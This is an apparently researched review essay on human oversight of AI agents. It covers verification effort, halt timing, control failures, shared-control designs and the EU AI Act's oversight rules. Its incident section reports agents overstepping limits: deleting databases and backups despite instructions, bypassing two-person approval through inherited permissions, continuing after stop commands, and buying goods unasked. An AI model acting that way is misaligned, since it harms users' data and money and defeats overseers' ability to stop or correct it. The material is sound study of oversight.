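Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. This is a sensible use of limited time if they judge the stakes correctly. Important reviews are still hard, though. Participants said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and one found that even changing a font size took much longer than expected. Whenever the agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

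Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues also did not measure how many errors developers missed by taking the shortcuts.

In interviews for *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 10 of 12 developers said they rarely reviewed agents' code line by line and inspected it only when the results were wrong. This works for visible failures, but developers have no reason to inspect the code when a defect leaves the results looking right.

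Checking an agent's work is harder for scientists who write their own code, because they often don't know what the correct result should be. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of one occasion when they had used AI for programming. About 53 percent mentioned running the code, while 3 percent mentioned automated tests and 2 percent a review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task.

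People were recalling a single task, and some may have done checks they didn't mention. But the pattern resembles the one in the experiment, where confidence was also a poor indicator of whether people had found a defect.

Reading AI-generated code more carefully seems to help people catch subtle bugs. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, a quarter of whom said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. While 99.1 percent said they had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, careful readers reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53). This correlation may exaggerate the benefit, because people who consider themselves careful may be less inclined to remember their mistakes.

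Knowing that an AI wrote the code may change how people review it, though not always in ways they notice. About half the reviewers surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they examined AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones, but they didn't use a greater variety of checks. They relied less on trust and on explanations of the code, and some added measures such as splitting a large change into smaller ones.

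*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 people as they reviewed code. Twenty said they had reviewed it the same way whether or not it was labelled as AI-written, but participants looked longer at the labelled code. Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors, since a reviewer can stare at billing code for several minutes without considering how it handles refunds.

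### The effort of checking

Even useful checks take effort, which can add up. Suppose careful checking takes five extra minutes for each piece of work. A supervisor who receives 12 pieces a day needs another hour, and one who receives 100 needs more than eight. Supervisors who answer for the result may feel they have to do the checking anyway. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who reported having to work harder with AI because they needed to go through its output line by line.

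*When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's online review of a conference paper, describes an experiment that tried to measure this burden. Fan and colleagues had 60 people complete three Python tasks. They compared working without AI with three forms of help from the same AI model: suggestions within the code, a chat window and a more structured set of prompts. With AI, participants had a lower immediate workload, finished faster and made fewer mistakes.

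But stress and fatigue increased over successive tasks. To see whether checking contributed, the researchers built a "verification-load" index from signs of difficulty such as failed attempts, time before the code first ran, repeated rewriting, pauses, and switching back and forth. The index statistically accounted for part of the increase.

That result could be explained by checking being tiring, but the index doesn't measure checking separately. Failed attempts and rewriting may also mean that a task is hard, which can tire people whoever writes the code. Participants used coding assistants in a single main session, so the results may not apply to someone who supervises agents every day.

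Fan and colleagues counted pauses as part of a burden, while Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed defects spent more time not typing. These findings are compatible, because the thinking that helps people find errors may also tire them. If so, a company that judged its supervisors by how quickly they reviewed an agent's work would discourage the careful checking needed to find errors.

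People may not notice the effort at the time. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers found it easier to understand code with AI help but reacted more slowly, which the researchers interpret as a higher mental workload. Their reactions were still slower during a later quiz without the AI. A supervisor who takes breaks based on how tired she feels may therefore take them too late.

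Some of the burden may come from how hard it is to see what an agent has done. Zhang and colleagues built a coding tool that shows which remembered instructions the agent is using and lets the developer change them. In an experiment with 132 people, those using the tool did substantially more monitoring and correcting than those using either of two more conventional systems. They also performed better on their tasks and reported no increase in workload. The workload ratings may have missed some of the effort, but the better performance is harder to dismiss. Other designs, such as spreadsheet agents that show each step of a calculation, make the work itself easier to inspect. If the treasurer could see each original date beside the agent's interpretation, she would no longer have to think of the test herself.

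## Watching an agent and stopping it in time

If the treasurer finds the wrong date only after the agent has emailed the receipts, she can send corrections, but she can't recall the emails. To keep the mistake from reaching donors, she has to notice it and stop the agent before it emails the receipts.

### How much time a supervisor has

A pause button gives effective control over a mistake only if:

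time to notice + time to decide + time for the halt to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

The time available to stop an agent starts running when it makes the mistake. Suppose it assigns a gift to the wrong tax year at 10:00 and will start sending receipts at 10:04. If the treasurer takes three minutes to spot the date and 30 seconds to check it against the original list, and the agent takes ten seconds to stop, it stops 20 seconds before the receipts would go out. If she spends the first minute answering the phone, it stops 40 seconds after it has started sending them.

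Often the harm builds up bit by bit. If she notices only once the mailing has begun, then:

receipts sent = receipts per second × seconds spent noticing, deciding and halting

Suppose an agent is sending donors two receipts a second. If a person takes 20 seconds to notice the problem and 15 to decide to stop the agent, and the halt takes another 5, 80 donors get a receipt before the agent stops. An instant halt would spare only ten of them.

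OpenAI has published times for each of these steps in its own research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* also described a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

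If every step took as long as allowed, the whole process would last 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt would account for about 1 percent of it. Alerts may come much sooner, but the first half hour starts only when the software detects something, which may be well after the trouble began. The 35 seconds applies only to the model's output, so a command the model has already sent to another computer may keep running.

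OpenAI's rule is also useful because indecision leads to a halt, whereas with an ordinary pause button, an agent keeps running while its supervisor decides. The system also stops model output if Control Room itself fails.

### Keeping up with an agent's output

In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at an assumed speed of 240 words a minute. But Anthropic's February study found that the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which is long enough to read about 180 words.

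This compares a mean with a median from a different study. A few very long turns can raise the mean, so the typical turn probably contains fewer than 2,400 words. But even the 600 words typical of a novice's session would take two and a half minutes to read.

Agents can produce long logs even when the answer is short. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two cities, among the birthplaces of American presidents, that were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

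A supervisor doesn't always have to keep up, because the agent waits for her at the end of each turn. She can read its output then, unless the agent has already done something irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its interface for software developers were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude Code takes about ten actions per turn, so if irreversible actions were equally likely at every step:

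chance of at least one irreversible action in a turn = 1 − 0.992^10 = 7.7 percent

That is roughly one turn in 13. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different products and irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending receipts, which consists almost entirely of them.

Longer turns give supervisors more time but require them to pay attention for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Some web agents have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites such as those of banks. Feng and colleagues warn that users may still become complacent or distracted in this mode.

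*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a Tesla driver who died in a collision after months of regular Autopilot use. The system was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings.

An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. But this helps only when something prompts the agent to ask. If it reads 04/05 as 5 April without flagging the date as ambiguous, it won't ask the treasurer which date is meant.

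### What a halt has to deal with

An agent may be in the middle of something when its supervisor presses Stop. Suppose the treasurer's agent is rewriting the dates of 1,000 gifts in a new format and has finished 400. The software could respond in three ways:

| Response to Stop | State of the file | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abort immediately | 400 gifts in the new format, 600 in the old | On restarting, the agent may convert the first 400 again |
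| Finish the current step | All 1,000 gifts in the new format | Any date error spreads to the other 600 |
| Roll back | All 1,000 gifts in the old format | Correct changes disappear, and emails already sent stay sent |

The best response depends on the action. Aborting makes sense if the agent is deleting files, but finishing the step may be safer if it has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another. Whichever response the designers choose, the supervisor needs to know what the agent completed. Feng and colleagues add that systems need safe procedures for what happens after a takeover. For example, if the treasurer corrects 50 dates by hand and then resumes the agent, it might overwrite her corrections.

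Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency switches and rollbacks will always work for agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events trip an automatic switch, and this is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. The objection to automatic switches applies less to a button that a person presses, since she can react to something nobody predicted if she notices it.

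When an action can be undone, the supervisor has more time to catch a mistake. If the charity's email program held every message for ten minutes before sending it, the treasurer would have ten more minutes to find the wrong date, which might help her more than a faster pause button.

### Failures to limit, stop or reverse an agent

To see how control fails in practice, Wang and colleagues classified 695 publicly reported incidents from two databases. They identified 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user took part in each contribution the system made. At high autonomy, the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. Four kinds of failure concern a supervisor's ability to limit an agent, stop it or reverse what it did:

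| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The user could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could effectively undo or repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Limits often failed because users had expressed them as instructions. Replit's agent deleted a company's database after the founder had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not block the action. Controls designed to block actions can also fail. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and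 bypassed the rule. The agent then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

A stop command can also fail. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails and repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop. It kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem and decided what to do, but stopping the agent took too long.

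In another case, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. A system that took 35 seconds to halt the agent would have been too slow, even if someone had decided to intervene immediately. The agent used an access key that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete the database. A more limited key would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to watch the agent.

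A designer can't make an agent's action reversible by adding an undo button afterwards if the action destroys what the undo would need. While clearing the cache of one project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's hard drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Another agent, testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back.

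Ninety percent of the incidents in which people had no time to intervene involved high autonomy, compared with 35 percent of all incidents. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because people who take part at every step usually have a chance to object. The databases also contain only failures that became public, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent.

Because all 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels, Wang and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails, not whether it fails. The incidents can't establish that, because nobody knows how many sessions at each level ended without trouble. Lower autonomy might still make failures much rarer.

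Their case for limiting particular actions is stronger. When a journalist asked OpenAI's web agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been allowed only to search, it would have returned a list instead of buying the eggs.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

The treasurer felt she had more influence than she did. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs that people can also have more influence than they feel they have. They built mock shopping, social media and video websites for 16 tasks. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data.

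The 22 participants did not know that the study was about manipulation. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, in a balanced order. Participants watched recordings of the agent, to avoid long waits and keep its behaviour the same for everyone. They could pause the recording, show approval by letting it continue, or show disagreement by skipping the task.

Supervisors avoided more of the manipulative designs, and the average avoidance rate across the 16 designs rose from 72 percent to 85 percent. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no difference in 4 and a worse result in 2.

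Some of that improvement belongs to the agent. When the researchers had tested Operator by itself, it had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Grouping the published rates in the same way gives:

| Designs | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 on which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

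If the recordings resembled those earlier runs, the second row is a better measure of what supervisors contributed. Avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent for the design with settings chosen in advance, but fell from 40 to 25 percent for the site that misled people into thinking they had to register. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a rate by nine points.

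Supervisors often succeeded by being cautious. Many ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping usually counted as avoiding the manipulation, whether or not they had recognised it. But every website in the experiment was manipulative, so we can't tell how often the same people would have stopped an agent on an honest one.

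Participants also seemed to notice less when supervising. When asked after each task whether they had noticed a manipulative design, they answered "no" 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when working alone. With 176 answers expected in each condition, this gap could be due to chance. Several people said they had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. The recordings may have encouraged this, since viewers couldn't scroll the page themselves.

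The evidence on effort and felt control comes from interviews. Eight people said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some were frustrated when it picked a product without asking them. Tang and colleagues conclude that supervising the agent increased mental effort and reduced people's sense of control, although they did not report ratings of either.

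Even with these weaknesses, the experiment suggests that a low sense of control doesn't prove supervision is failing. People can feel overloaded and left out while their caution prevents harm. To measure how much harm they prevented, researchers would need to compare supervised runs with runs where the same agent continued unsupervised. They would also need a live agent to test whether people could stop it in time, because a recording stops instantly and has no lasting effects.

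### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless if the supervisor can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They set out four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. One of their cases comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks.

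The agent had to analyse a video of a walking fruit fly and label each frame by whether a leg was on the ground or moving through the air. Tracking software had recorded the leg's position in every frame. The agent had to calculate the leg's speed from these positions, smooth out the noise and label the leg as moving whenever its speed exceeded a cutoff. A second file showed when the fly was walking, because the labels are misleading while it stands still or grooms itself.

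The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another language used for scientific work, starts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up one frame off, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

To catch this error, a supervisor needs the *knowledge* that the two languages count differently. *Observation* requires a display that lines up the labels with the fly's movements. Ryo, the lead researcher, does a quick check by graphing the left and right front legs, whose movements should alternate. The graph can reveal some mistakes, but not this one, because the legs would still alternate if the labels were one frame out. *Control* could mean requiring the agent to use one numbering system or to get approval before using the labels. *Intervention* means correcting the shift before later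 analyses depend on it.

The first two conditions reduce the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem and decide what to do. Control can delay or prevent an irreversible step. According to Passi and Singh, however, companies tend to focus on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Their fieldwork makes that argument plausible but doesn't measure how much each condition contributes. The laboratory also reviewed its agents' work after each run instead of watching continuously. The case therefore illustrates what a live supervisor would need but doesn't test whether anyone could catch the error in time.

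### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require several of these conditions for "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in education or the administration of justice, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Many agents fall outside this category, probably including one that prepares a charity's receipts.

Companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

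- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

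Article 14 requires more than a stop button, and it refers to a safe state because an abrupt halt can cause damage. But it doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the halt always comes too late, though providers would have to work out what that means for a particular agent. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

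Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. They also see a gap between the duties of providers and those of the organisations that use the systems. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use when certain risks arise. But the researchers think the Act does not clearly require them to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. For example, a provider could supply a button that stops an agent within a second, but its customer could still ask one employee to watch 50 agents at once.

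## Dividing control between the person and the system

An employee who watches 50 agents can't look at everything they do, and even the charity treasurer has no time to check all 1,000 gifts. She may choose badly what to check, but if the software chooses for her, it may leave out something only she would have noticed. Under shared control, the system narrows the options or advises on them, and the person chooses. Education researchers have tried several forms of shared control with novices, who often choose poorly by themselves.

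### Advice on what to study next

The lightest form of shared control leaves every decision to the learner. In *MAIS*, Tennyson (1993) describes "advisement" as telling learners how they are progressing and what instruction they still need. A student might hear that she hasn't reached the required standard and should study more examples, but she can still choose to stop.

The idea of dividing control goes back to Tennyson's *Instructional control strategies and content structure as design variables in concept acquisition* (1980), an experiment with 135 undergraduates. Students who made their own choices with advice learned the concepts better than students who chose without it. They also needed less time and fewer examples than students whose program made the decisions.

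Later results were mixed. Brinkerhoff, Klein and colleagues (2005) list four studies in which advice improved achievement and three in which it made no significant difference. Tennyson wrote or co-wrote three of the four that found an improvement. Advised students finished sooner in some experiments, but in one from 1983 they studied for longer, while students without advice stopped early and scored lower. Both results make sense if the advice corrects students' judgment of when they have studied enough.

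In 2002 Bell and Kozlowski tested a fuller kind of advice in a complex training simulation. Their program gave trainees feedback on their progress and advice on what to study and practise next, based on their past performance. According to Kanar and Bell (2013), in *Guiding Learners through Technology-Based Instruction*, trainees with this guidance worked through the material in a better order than trainees who had the same freedom but no guidance. They were also more confident, knew more, performed better and were better at applying their skills to a new situation.

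In *The Effects of Guidance on Learning and Training Performance*, Bell (1999) studied 276 trainees and separated advice about what to do from guidance aimed at their feelings. The advice substantially changed what trainees studied and practised, and in what order, while the emotional guidance made them try harder.

The wording of advice can also matter. Kanar and Bell had 130 people practise a simulation nine times with permissive guidance ("you may"), directive guidance ("you should") or no guidance. Those given directive guidance learned the strategic skills fastest. A message saying that the treasurer "should" check five gifts may therefore work better than one saying that she "may", although Kanar and Bell's participants were learning a skill, not looking for someone else's mistakes.

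Research in schools gives some idea of what the advice should cover. The meta-analysis *Automated, adaptive guidance for K–12 education* found that automated guidance worked better than the guidance in typical teaching, especially for students with little prior knowledge. Guidance that encouraged students to monitor themselves was more likely to help than guidance that covered only the content.

### Choosing from a shortlist

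A program can also make part of the decision itself. Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer (2008), in *Selecting Learning Tasks*, had 55 Dutch health students solve problems about diet and body weight. After each problem, the program scored the student's competence and asked how much effort the problem had taken. It then adjusted the amount of help in the next one:

levels of support to remove = competence − effort

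A student with a competence score of 5 who reported an effort of 2 lost three levels of support, enough to go from a worked example to a problem with no help. A student with the reverse scores gained three levels. The formula includes effort because two students can do equally well while one of them is struggling.

Some students then picked one of three problems, which had the same difficulty and support and differed only in details such as the age and habits of the person described. The program picked for other students. To test the adjustments separately, the researchers gave some students problems adapted to a partner's scores instead of their own.

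A week later, students whose problems had been matched to their own scores got 13.55 out of 17 on a test, compared with 11.98 for the others. They also found the problems less effortful but spent 130 minutes on them, while the others spent 87. The researchers adjusted the test scores for this difference. But the adaptation itself had lengthened the training, so the adjusted scores don't show how much students would have learned in equal time.

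Choosing from the shortlist did not improve test scores or make the lesson more interesting. Students who chose reported putting slightly more effort into understanding (4.49 out of 7, compared with 4.07), which the researchers treat as a sign of motivation. The gain in learning came from the program's part of the decision. Kanar and Bell cite this experiment as evidence that guidance works better than either full learner control or program control, but it had no group with full learner control, and the students who chose scored no better than those who didn't.

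The same researchers suspected that the options had been too alike. In *Combining shared control with variability over surface features* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2009), 94 students practised problems about genetic inheritance. Some could choose only among problems with the same species and trait as before, while others could choose problems with new species and traits. On a test of new problems, students with varied options scored 7.04 out of 12, compared with 5.26 for those with similar options.

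Even the better group did not significantly outperform students whose program had chosen for them. Students who chose were also less confident in their ability than students who didn't (4.49 versus 4.98 out of 7). Having a choice can apparently make novices less sure of themselves.

### Support that fades

Because of the expertise reversal effect, a program that keeps giving the same help will eventually give too much. *Designing Adaptive Instructional Environments* (Durlach and Ray, 2011) describes an experiment by Kalyuga and Sweller in which a program adjusted its algebra help for each of 26 high school students. The program asked for only the first step of a solution, which quickly showed how much each student could do mentally. It then gave students partly solved equations and left more steps blank as they improved.

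Students in the comparison group also had help that faded, but on a partner's schedule. Those whose help followed their own progress learned more, with an effect size equivalent to a d of about 0.9. Such a large effect from so few students is probably an overestimate. Durlach and Ray discuss only experiments in which adaptation produced a significant benefit, so we can't tell from their review how often adaptation fails.

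Another experiment in the review suggests that a correct answer isn't always a good reason to withdraw help. Forbes-Riley and Litman taught physics to 41 people with software that gave extra tutoring after wrong answers. People learned more when the software also gave extra tutoring after correct but hesitant answers. A human listener judged which answers were hesitant, so the experiment doesn't show that software could detect hesitation.

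### Taking part while an agent plans and works

A user can share control with an agent by helping to write the plan, approving steps as the agent carries them out, or both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these kinds of involvement among 248 people, who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The study measured how much people trusted the agent and how well the person and agent performed together.

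The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary while the agent carried it out. But people were too quick to trust plans that only seemed plausible. Involving people in planning therefore gives little protection if they can't recognise a bad plan, and involving them while the agent carries it out gives them another chance to notice the problem.

PISTA, an agent for Excel, focuses on that later stage. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, designed it to pause whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause the user can see the formula, the cells it reads and an explanation, and can question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison. Before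 it starts, it also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as what to do about missing values.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Average result | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
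| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People felt more in control with PISTA and found it more helpful, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But the results were hardly better. The gain of three percentage points is less than a sixth of one requirement, since each task had five. The count of issues includes some that the software found. With only 16 people, differences this small could also be due to chance.

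Participants explained the agent's work in more detail after using PISTA, which suggests that they understood it better, but they may have been repeating the explanations PISTA had just given them. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a final review, but this conclusion relies largely on what participants said. A test with deliberately planted errors would be more convincing.

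The researchers do not report how long the tasks took, so we don't know how much time the pauses added. Participants gave fewer instructions with PISTA than with the ordinary agent, which averaged 4.00, although the paper gives PISTA's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another. In an earlier trial, people found that too many small steps disrupted their work and that steps combining too much were hard to check.

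One participant trusted PISTA so much more that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That is reasonable if the pauses have already shown them the important decisions. If they haven't, feeling involved could make a supervisor less careful.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

PISTA shows people what the agent has done and then invites them to question it. Cognitive forcing instead makes them think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on 199 people and found that it made them less likely to follow wrong advice. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

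Sabouri and colleagues note that users preferred less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. If supervisors can turn off a demanding exercise, those who need it may well do so, much as some students given a Socratic assistant turned to another chatbot.

The Berlin experiment with an AI tutor showed that thinking first doesn't guarantee a better result. But a supervisor who makes her own prediction can compare it with the agent's answer.

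Experiments with spreadsheets come closer to a supervisor's work because people had to find mistakes, though the mistakes were their own. Durlach and Ray report that Mathan and Koedinger used two versions of a program to teach adults to write formulas. One version pointed out each wrong formula immediately. The other waited until learners thought they had finished, then told them to look for errors before it offered further help. People who had to look for errors learned more, with effect sizes from 0.33 to 1.05 across several tests in two experiments.

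Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to agents. *Calibrating Human Control in Agentic AI* (Haq and Chiu, 2026) proposes an experiment in which people supervise an agent that sorts customer-support requests. Haq and Chiu plan to vary the agent's autonomy, whether it shows its uncertainty, and how much effort people need to override it. They will treat that effort as a drawback and what people learn as a possible benefit.

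Cognitive forcing can be practical only for a small part of an agent's work. If predicting the tax year of a gift takes the treasurer 30 seconds, five predictions take two and a half minutes, but 1,000 take more than eight hours.

### One agent with a novice and an expert supervisor

Suppose the treasurer and a volunteer who is new to tax both supervise the agent that prepares the charity's receipts. The following design is an inference from the evidence, and none of these studies tested it.

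| | Volunteer | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Chooses between two readings of 04/05, with help | Answers the same question without help and can add her own rules |
| Before seeing the agent's dates | Works out the tax year for five gifts, starting from a worked example | Does the same without the example |
| Before the receipts go out | Marks flagged gifts as right, wrong or unsure | Settles the unsure ones, picks other gifts to check and decides whether to send |
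| What the system flags | Gifts whose tax year depends on how one reads the date, with the agent's reading and the tax rule | The same gifts and the agent's reading, without the tax rule |
| When support ends | The worked example shrinks as the volunteer catches planted errors | The five predictions become less frequent on the same condition |

The opening question gives the volunteer a shortlist of two dates, 4 May and 5 April. Unlike the problems in Corbalan and colleagues' first study, these options differ in a way that matters. To help the volunteer choose, the system could show another entry from the same list as the ambiguous date, such as 25/12, which makes sense only if the day comes first. The treasurer probably already knows the format.

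Both then predict some dates before they see the agent's version. The treasurer has to do this too, because experts can also accept a plausible wrong answer. The instruction should be directive ("Work out the tax year for these five gifts"), since Kanar and Bell's trainees learned strategic skills faster from that kind of wording.

The software can flag only the gifts whose tax year would change if the day and month were swapped. This is true for only 50 of the 365 dates in a year, so if gifts arrive evenly through the year, it would flag about 137 of the 1,000. It should check the dates in the original list, so that the agent's mistake can't affect which gifts the software flags.

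To decide when the volunteer needs less help, the software could put one wrong gift among five in each batch and remove it before any receipts go out. Catching the planted error in three batches running would be a reasonable condition for shortening the worked example. Someone who picked a gift at random each time would manage that only once in 125 attempts:

(1/5) × (1/5) × (1/5) = 0.008

If the volunteer finds the error but marks their answer as unsure, the help should stay, as it did for the hesitant physics students. If they later miss an error, the help should come back.

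Some features should never fade. Both supervisors need to see how the agent has read the dates, and the agent should always stop before it sends anything. The treasurer then decides whether to send it, because a wrong receipt can't be recalled and she is more likely to recognise a problem that the flags don't cover.

### When the system directs attention to the wrong place

A system that tells people where to look also tells them, in effect, where they needn't look. Because of automation bias, bad flags could leave a supervisor worse off than none:

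share of errors found = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here f is the share of errors that the system flags, a is the supervisor's chance of catching a flagged error, and b is her chance of catching an unflagged one. Suppose the treasurer would find 40 percent of the errors without flags. With flags, she finds 90 percent of the flagged errors but only 10 percent of the unflagged ones, because she gives those less attention.

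| Share of errors flagged | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 37.5% | 40% |
| 60% | 58% |

With these invented figures, the system helps only if it flags more than 37.5 percent of the errors. The treasurer can't tell from the flags alone whether it meets that threshold, because a small number of flags could mean either that the system misses many errors or that there are few to find.

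The danger is greatest when the agent helps decide what its supervisor looks at. PISTA suggests questions for users to ask about its own work. These may help people who don't know where to begin, but they are unlikely to point users to an ambiguity the agent has missed. The plausible plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* show a similar problem, because they direct users' attention to the steps the agent described.

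Changing when people see the flags gives some protection. If the treasurer looks for errors before seeing the flags, they can't influence her search. This takes longer, and she may search less carefully once she knows she will see the flags later.

Another option is to check some unflagged gifts at random. If 2 percent of those gifts are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including at least one error. If the same fault recurs every month and she takes a new sample each time, her chance of having met it within six months is:

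1 − (0.98^20)^6 = 91 percent

Random checks are therefore a good way to discover that the flags keep missing certain errors, provided she recognises an error when she sees it, but they do little to protect the donors in the first month.

An independent check can protect those donors only if it doesn't share the agent's mistake. A second AI model that starts from the agent's finished spreadsheet will have no basis for flagging the date 5 April. Some automatic checks on actions avoid part of this problem by ignoring the agent's explanations, but they may still rely on data the agent already misread.

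The charity's bank statement is a better source, because the bank recorded the payments without using the agent or the donation lists. A short program could match each gift to a payment by name and amount and flag any difference in the tax year. It would miss cash gifts and might mismatch two equal gifts from the same donor, so the treasurer would have to check those herself.

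## Whether supervising an agent builds or erodes skill

The treasurer can settle those cases because she prepared the charity's receipts by hand for years before it had an agent. Knowing the subject helps people get good work from an agent, and they usually gain that knowledge through practice. Supervisors are therefore learners too, even if nobody has set out to teach them. Now that the agent assigns the gifts to tax years, the treasurer gets less practice and could lose her skill, and the volunteer may never get any practice and could fail to acquire it.

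### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known version of this argument comes from Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about industrial plants. When a plant is automated, its operators mostly monitor it, but they may still have to take over when something goes wrong. They then need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Automation also tends to take over the easy parts of a job, which leaves people with the hard parts and less practice for them.

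An operator can call a more experienced colleague instead of taking over. The volunteer could likewise call the treasurer, but only as long as the treasurer keeps her own skill.

The studies that Bainbridge cites for this comparison show that experienced operators control a process better than inexperienced ones. They don't show that monitoring turns experienced operators into inexperienced ones. That is an inference, and it needs its own evidence because supervising a charity's agent takes knowledge of tax rather than manual skill.

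### The argument applied to AI agents

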